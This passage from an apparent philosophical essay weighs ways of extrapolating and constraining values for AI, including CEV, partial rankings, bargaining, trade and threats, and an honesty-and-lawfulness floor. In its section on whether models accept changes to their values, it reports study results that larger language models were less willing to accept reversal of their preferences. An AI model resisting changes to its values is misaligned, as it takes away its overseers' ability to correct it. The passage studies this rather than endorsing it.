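Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. Developers train most large language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the same websites, and then train them further to be helpful assistants. A larger model usually learns the patterns in its data more accurately, so if several models learn from much the same text, the more capable ones should resemble one another more closely. Similarly, when several painters copy the same portrait, the better painters'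 copies look more alike, whether or not the portrait looked like the sitter.

Later work on factual questions partly supports this explanation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. So capable models can also grow more alike in their mistakes, and their agreement about values isn't much evidence that they have reasoned their way to the right ones.

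Two other results in *Utility Engineering* suggest that capability doesn't force a model into one set of preferences. When the researchers told a model to answer as different American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Playing a role isn't the same as having a goal, but the model could represent such different preferences and choose by any of them. The researchers also trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Fairly simple training changed its preferences substantially, raising its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%.

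A better test would train equally capable models on deliberately different texts and towards different goals, let them reflect, and check whether their preferences still grew more alike as their abilities improved. Mazeika and colleagues told the models to reply with only "A" or "B", so the study measures how preferences vary with capability, not how they change after a long argument. It is therefore evidence about the models' values, but only weak evidence about the values that better reasoning would produce.

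#### Whether models accept changes to their values

The study also has some evidence about constraints. A procedure's result is more stable if it doesn't depend on the order of the options. Some models tend to pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, but the larger models did this less often than the smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues think a model does this when it is indifferent, since the utilities they fitted predicted its choices better once they averaged over both orders. This is a milder problem than the philosophers had, because the philosophers' answers varied with the cases they had already thought about. GPT-4o's preferences also stayed much the same when the question came after long software logs, but those logs contained no moral arguments that might have changed them.

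Another experiment tested changes in values more directly. The researchers described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how much the model liked each future. Larger models were less willing to accept the reversal of a strong preference. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers say they don't show that present models actively resist changes. But goal-content integrity predicts such answers, and they suggest that the larger models would favour constraints that protect their existing preferences. As long as those preferences are similar, the models might accept the same constraints.

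## How to choose constraints when minds disagree

A designer can't count on everyone's preferences being alike, so it may matter who chooses the constraints. She may also have to choose long before people stop disagreeing. Even if no constraint is privileged, she has several ways to choose, each with a drawback.

### Choosing by one's own values

The simplest option is for her to pick the constraints she likes and say why. She might exclude the egoist novel because she doesn't want its readers to stop caring about strangers. If she admits this instead of presenting the exclusion as a requirement of reason, other people can see which value they would have to share to agree with her. Waiting for the facts to settle the question isn't better, because they may never settle it and waiting has consequences too.

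A machine that has no values yet can't follow the advice to "decide for yourself", and a machine that did whatever Denny would do would make everyone live with Denny's tastes. But the machine's designer can follow the advice by deciding how it should extrapolate, rather than what the world should be like. She may have no idea how people should live in a thousand years and still be fairly sure that the change should be gradual. Her procedure could move to a slightly different world that people would like better, let their values adjust a little, and repeat.

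This avoids a leap to a distant utopia that a faulty model recommends. It also has a bias, since it never leads to a world that people can reach only by first going through something they dislike. Someone who thinks the best worlds are like that would want a different constraint.

Choosing by one's own values also assumes that one already has them. Suppose Denny accepts that he should do whatever he would do with full information, and one day he gets it. When he asks whether to buy the piano, his rule is to do what a fully informed Denny would do. He is now that Denny, so the rule doesn't give him an answer, and he has to decide. His decision will partly make him someone who cares more about music, or more about strangers, and not only reflect a value he already had.

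On this view, idealised selves are advisers, with only the authority Denny gives them. He might listen closely to a version of himself who has met the families affected by malaria, and less closely to one whose reasons he can't follow. He could reject their advice even if every idealisation procedure gave the same result. If every idealised Denny turned out to be cruel, that would be an alarming fact about him, but he could still decide to stay kind.

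This seems a good description of what people have to do when reflection doesn't give them an answer. But on this account it is hard to say that anyone has chosen wrongly, as with the young man who wants to fix his values at eighteen. If Denny's decision helps to make the piano right for him, we can call it a mistake only by pointing to something else he cares about.

Denny would probably care a great deal about the outcome of a decision like this, even if he couldn't show that his choice was correct. That would make it different from tossing a coin, which suits people who don't mind the result.

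### Whether this allows imposing one's choice on others

A designer who picks a procedure for everybody also helps create other people's values. The online essay *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that if a small group ever controls a powerful AI, it must not lock in its own moral opinions. It would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in theirs 2,000 years ago. The group should prevent catastrophe and then hand the future to a healthy process in which values can mature. According to the essay, if the group does this properly, it shouldn't matter who is in it.

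One commenter replies that there is no neutral process for deciding the future. Many procedures allow values to evolve, but most of them are bad, and whoever picks a good one influences the result. The commenter doesn't mind this, and still supports, as a moral ideal, an AI that tries to help everyone and responds to everyone's point of view. The commenter doubts that self-interested cooperation could replace this ideal, because such cooperation gives too much weight to the powerful.

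Another commenter expects people to agree after reflection about questions like slavery. They may still disagree about chocolate and vanilla, but each can have the flavor they prefer. This is reassuring about many differences between people, but it doesn't answer the first commenter's main worry, which was about different ways of extrapolating the same people.

The first commenter seems right that no procedure is neutral, but some influence the result much more than others. A teacher who has her class vote on where to go for its school trip influences the result, since drawing lots might have sent the pupils somewhere else. She would influence it far more by booking a museum visit herself.

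If no constraint is correct, then "respect everyone's constraints" isn't correct either, so the arbitrariness of constraints doesn't oblige a designer to respect other people's. It doesn't entitle her to impose her own, either. What she has reason to do depends on what she cares about. If she wants people to live by their own values, she has a reason to give them a say. The paperclip maximiser has no such reason, and other people would have to stop it or strike a deal with it.

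### Acting on what many procedures share

A more cautious designer could use a set S of procedures that she finds reasonable, rather than just one. She would count option x as better than option y for agent a only if x ranks above y in E(a, C) for every C in S. This gives a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of options unranked.

Farida could use this method for her brother's money. She can give it to his monastery, give it to flood relief, leave it in savings or buy lottery tickets. Suppose three procedures give these rankings, from best to worst:

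- Keeping his vow fixed: monastery, relief, savings, lottery.
- Letting him experience the life he gave up: relief, savings, monastery, lottery.
- Adding only facts: relief, monastery, savings, lottery.

The three procedures agree on four of the six comparisons. They all rank flood relief above savings and put the lottery last. They disagree about how the monastery compares with relief and with savings. So Farida can rule out the lottery and the savings account without settling what to do about the vow, but she still has to choose between the monastery and flood relief.

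Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* discusses how to guide someone when it is indeterminate what she morally ought to do. Farida could toss a coin, which seems acceptable if she does it once. But if she treats every unranked pair as a free choice, she can end up with a worse option than the one she started with. Suppose she pledges the money to flood relief, switches the pledge to the monastery, and later decides to leave the money in savings. The partial ranking allows both switches, but all three procedures rank savings below relief. To avoid this, she has to remember which options she has already turned down.

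Doing nothing isn't always safe either. If Farida waited for the procedures to agree on a single best option, the money would stay in savings.

The main drawback is that, as with Denny and the bricks, the result depends on which procedures count as reasonable. If someone added a fourth procedure, in which Farida's brother spends a month with lottery salesmen and comes back with the ranking lottery, savings, monastery, relief, the procedures would no longer all agree on any of the four comparisons. Farida would reject this procedure, and most people would agree with her, but they might disagree about rejecting the one that lets him experience life outside the monastery.

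### Using people's own preferences about their preferences

The designer could also count each person's preferences about their preferences as one influence among many on the procedure. The village boy's wish to lose his pity shows why these preferences shouldn't automatically override the other influences.

One way to choose constraints is to start with the small everyday judgments people make, such as that one outcome is better than another, that an action was a mistake, or that somebody is dangerous. Judgments a person would make in ordinary situations close to the real one also count. For example, a man who would have wanted sushi had he walked past the restaurant has some preference for it. His judgments after brain surgery don't count, because almost anyone would endorse almost anything under extreme enough conditions. The preferences he would have after a million years of reflection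 count only to the extent that he now wants them to.

The designer then weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it, and lets preferences about preferences raise or lower the weights. Suppose Fred's hatred of Steve has a strength of 3 and his wish to be rid of it has a strength of 5. If the wish subtracts from the hatred, the hatred's weight falls to zero. If the boy's pity has a strength of 4 and his wish to lose it a strength of 1, the pity keeps a weight of 3. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

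Adding up weighted preferences isn't always a good way to combine them. Suppose a man wants to be both rich and generous. One possible life scores 10 for wealth and 0 for generosity, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first life by 10 to 9, even though he wouldn't be generous in it. If the designer instead judges each life by its lower score, the second wins by 4 to 0. She could use something like this rule for preferences about what sort of person to be, and addition for the rest. A person with strong enough views about how to combine preferences could change these rules, but the designer would have to decide how strong those views must be.

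The result should at least look familiar to the person, since it depends mostly on judgments they already make. The aim is an adequate result, and the method doesn't assume that a perfect one exists.

Many people have bad preferences about their preferences, which is a serious objection to the method. For example, a man might want above all never to doubt his leader. The method might protect that wish forever and give him a share of the future to shape accordingly. This is especially worrying for someone who thinks moral realism may be true. People with different preferences about their preferences would end up with different values, and if there is one moral truth, they can't all be right. On this view, the method should improve people's ability to do philosophy before it fixes their values, even if some of them don't want that.

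A defender could give less weight to bad preferences about preferences, and more to ordinary preferences such as the boy's pity. This probably gives better results, but somebody has to decide which preferences are bad, and that brings back the designer's own values. The method also has trouble with some people whose preferences seem good. Amara wants to work out what is best by doing philosophy well. A procedure that followed her wishes would need an account of how to do philosophy well, and choosing one is one of the decisions the procedure was supposed to avoid.

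### Bargaining

If people can't agree on the constraints, they may still be able to agree on a compromise. Take the earlier scores that the hedonist, the traditionalist and the paperclip maximiser gave to procedures A, B and C:

| | A: every experience | B: founding commitments fixed | C: only facts | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Traditionalist | 1 | 9 | 6 | 5.3 |
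| Paperclip maximiser | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |

The last column shows each agent's expected score if they draw lots and the winner imposes their favourite procedure. For the hedonist, this is (9 + 2 + 6)/3, or about 5.7. Under C, she and the traditionalist each get 6, and the maximiser gets 8. All three do better than they would expect to by drawing lots, so all three should accept C. They don't have to give up any values or believe that C is correct. They also don't have to decide how one agent's points compare with another's, because each agent compares only its own scores.

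This works because the agents will draw lots if they don't reach an agreement. If the hedonist can already impose A, she gets 9 without an agreement and will refuse C. She will also refuse C if her chance p of imposing A is more than 10% and they draw lots when she fails. She then expects 9p + 5.67(1 − p), which is more than the 6 she gets from C.

The others could then offer her a mixture, such as a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of C. If p is 20%, all three would prefer this to no agreement. But as her position gets stronger, she can demand a higher chance of A, and once she is certain to get her way, nothing in the table gives her a reason to agree.

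The result also depends on who takes part. If the hedonist has a twin with the same goals who gets her own ticket in the draw, A wins half the time. The hedonist then expects (9 + 9 + 2 + 6)/4, or 6.5, so she refuses C. The bargainers therefore need rules about who counts and what happens if talks fail. The hedonist and the maximiser will disagree about those rules for much the same reasons as they disagree about A and C. A designer could insist on equal lots because they seem fair, but the maximiser doesn't care about fairness and would accept them only if it couldn't get anything better.

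In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad recommend a parliamentary approach to aligning AI and suggest ways to develop and test it. As with a parliament of one person's possible selves, somebody first has to choose the members and the voting rule.

#### Trade and threats

The agents may not need to share a procedure. The traditionalist's community could use B while the hedonist's uses A. If each agent cares mainly about its own community, each could do almost as well as if its preferred procedure applied to everyone.

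In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe similar deals on a much larger scale. People with fairly ordinary moral views might be content with a wonderful Milky Way, leaving all the other galaxies we can reach to total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, even if one was much smaller than the other. Sometimes one project can serve two different views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could together create beings who are blissful and wise.

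Trade works less well if both sides want as many resources as possible for very specific purposes. It can also be harder between people whose views look similar. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who agree that worship is very important but worship different gods. Each might find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other, since there may be no way to worship both gods at once. Two people who want to protect everyone's founding commitments, but disagree about which ones, could have the same problem.

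Separate procedures also leave some people out. A child born in the traditionalist's community might have preferred A if anyone had asked her, but neither community had a reason to ask. The traditionalist may also care what happens to the hedonist's children, in which case leaving the hedonists alone means giving up something that matters to him.

Threats are a worse problem. In another of their examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness.

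The same could happen to a bargain about constraints. Suppose the traditionalist builds a machine that would run procedure D, which all three agents score at 0, and says he will switch it on unless the others accept B. If they believe him, they do better by agreeing. Under B, the traditionalist gets 9, the hedonist gets 2 and the maximiser gets 1, although C would have given the hedonist 6 and the maximiser 8.

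The bargainers could agree to ignore threats, but they would need to know which offers count as threats. The usual test compares what someone proposes to do with what would have happened otherwise. If the traditionalist had planned to run D anyway, his offer to stop would look more like a concession. Ruling out threats therefore requires another decision about the fallback. Trying to rule them out still seems well worth it, since almost everyone could be worse off in a world where threats work.

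The timing of a bargain matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people might settle for a comfortable life now, but may want more and more of something harder to supply once they are very rich. A designer who favours modest goals might therefore want everyone to bargain early, while someone who expects to become powerful would rather wait.

### Limiting what extrapolation may decide

Disagreement about constraints matters less when fewer decisions depend on extrapolation. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum standard for AI systems that no preferences, even idealised ones, can override. Under this standard, an AI should aim to solve the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It can still adapt to different cultures within these limits, for example by giving different career advice to people who care more about family and those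 who care more about independence.

Kazeev and Phan contrast this with CEV. If idealised humanity approved of some kindly lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell them. Suppose patients are more likely to take a medicine if they overestimate how well it works. An AI that cared only about their health might learn to exaggerate. Under the floor, it could choose its words carefully and explain things gradually, but it couldn't make false claims.

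The floor would also settle the case of Fred and Steve without extrapolation. An AI that has to act lawfully won't help Fred kill Steve, whether Fred is ashamed of his hatred or proud of it.

The most obvious objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence belongs to a tradition, but say that each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on what people prefer. A claim is accurate if it matches reality, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. They also argue that accuracy, competence, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goals.

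Their second argument is much stronger for accuracy and competence than for the rest. A paperclip maximiser needs accurate beliefs, but it may do very well by lying to everyone else, and Kazeev and Phan concede that honesty and lawfulness aren't guaranteed to survive extrapolation. Their point about tests doesn't solve this problem, because a test can show that a statement is a lie without showing that avoiding lies should matter more than a patient's health. Many people would still choose honesty as a constraint, for good reasons, but a mind with other goals wouldn't have to.

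The floor also overrides preferences that many people have. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which 54% of people in Lebanon had used personal connections to get public services. They think an AI shouldn't help with this kind of favouritism even where it is normal, because helping would strengthen the corrupt institutions that make people rely on connections.

In other cases, the floor may exclude less than they hope. They mention violence against children as an example of a common practice that AI companies shouldn't endorse, but note that parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. An honest and accurate AI would tell a father in one of these places about the harm, but he might care more about obedience. To refuse to help him, the AI would then need a judgment about what matters for children, which it can't get from honesty or the local law.

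*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection to CEV, which is that it treats moral disagreement as if it came from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our better selves would reject. Leibo and colleagues think people may disagree fundamentally and still live together, because laws, courts, customs and other arrangements keep their conflicts under control. They would rather study how these work than look for a hidden goal that everyone shares. They also doubt that there is a single correct way of reasoning that everybody accepts, which would make even "thought faster" a disputed constraint.

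This complaint is somewhat unfair to CEV, which acts only where extrapolated wishes agree and so allows for lasting disagreement. But the complaint does count against expecting much agreement. Leibo and colleagues discuss a story of Yudkowsky's in which religious fundamentalists are about to finish a powerful AI. The fundamentalists imagine that an atheist had built it first, and wonder how they could have persuaded him not to impose his views. In the end, both sides accept that they shouldn't impose their morality on each other. But the fundamentalists, like the hedonist who can already impose A, lose something by holding back, so the story works only if they already care about fairness or are open to arguments for it.

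Leibo and colleagues would pay more attention to whoever loses. Every decision about a shared AI disappoints some group, and they think a society does well only if that group still has reason to take part. A designer might therefore let people challenge the constraints later and make early decisions easy to reverse. This would make good decisions less secure, since a group that gained power could reverse them too. Existing customs aren't a safe guide either. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people once considered slavery appropriate, and those who ended it had to reject some of their societies' rules.
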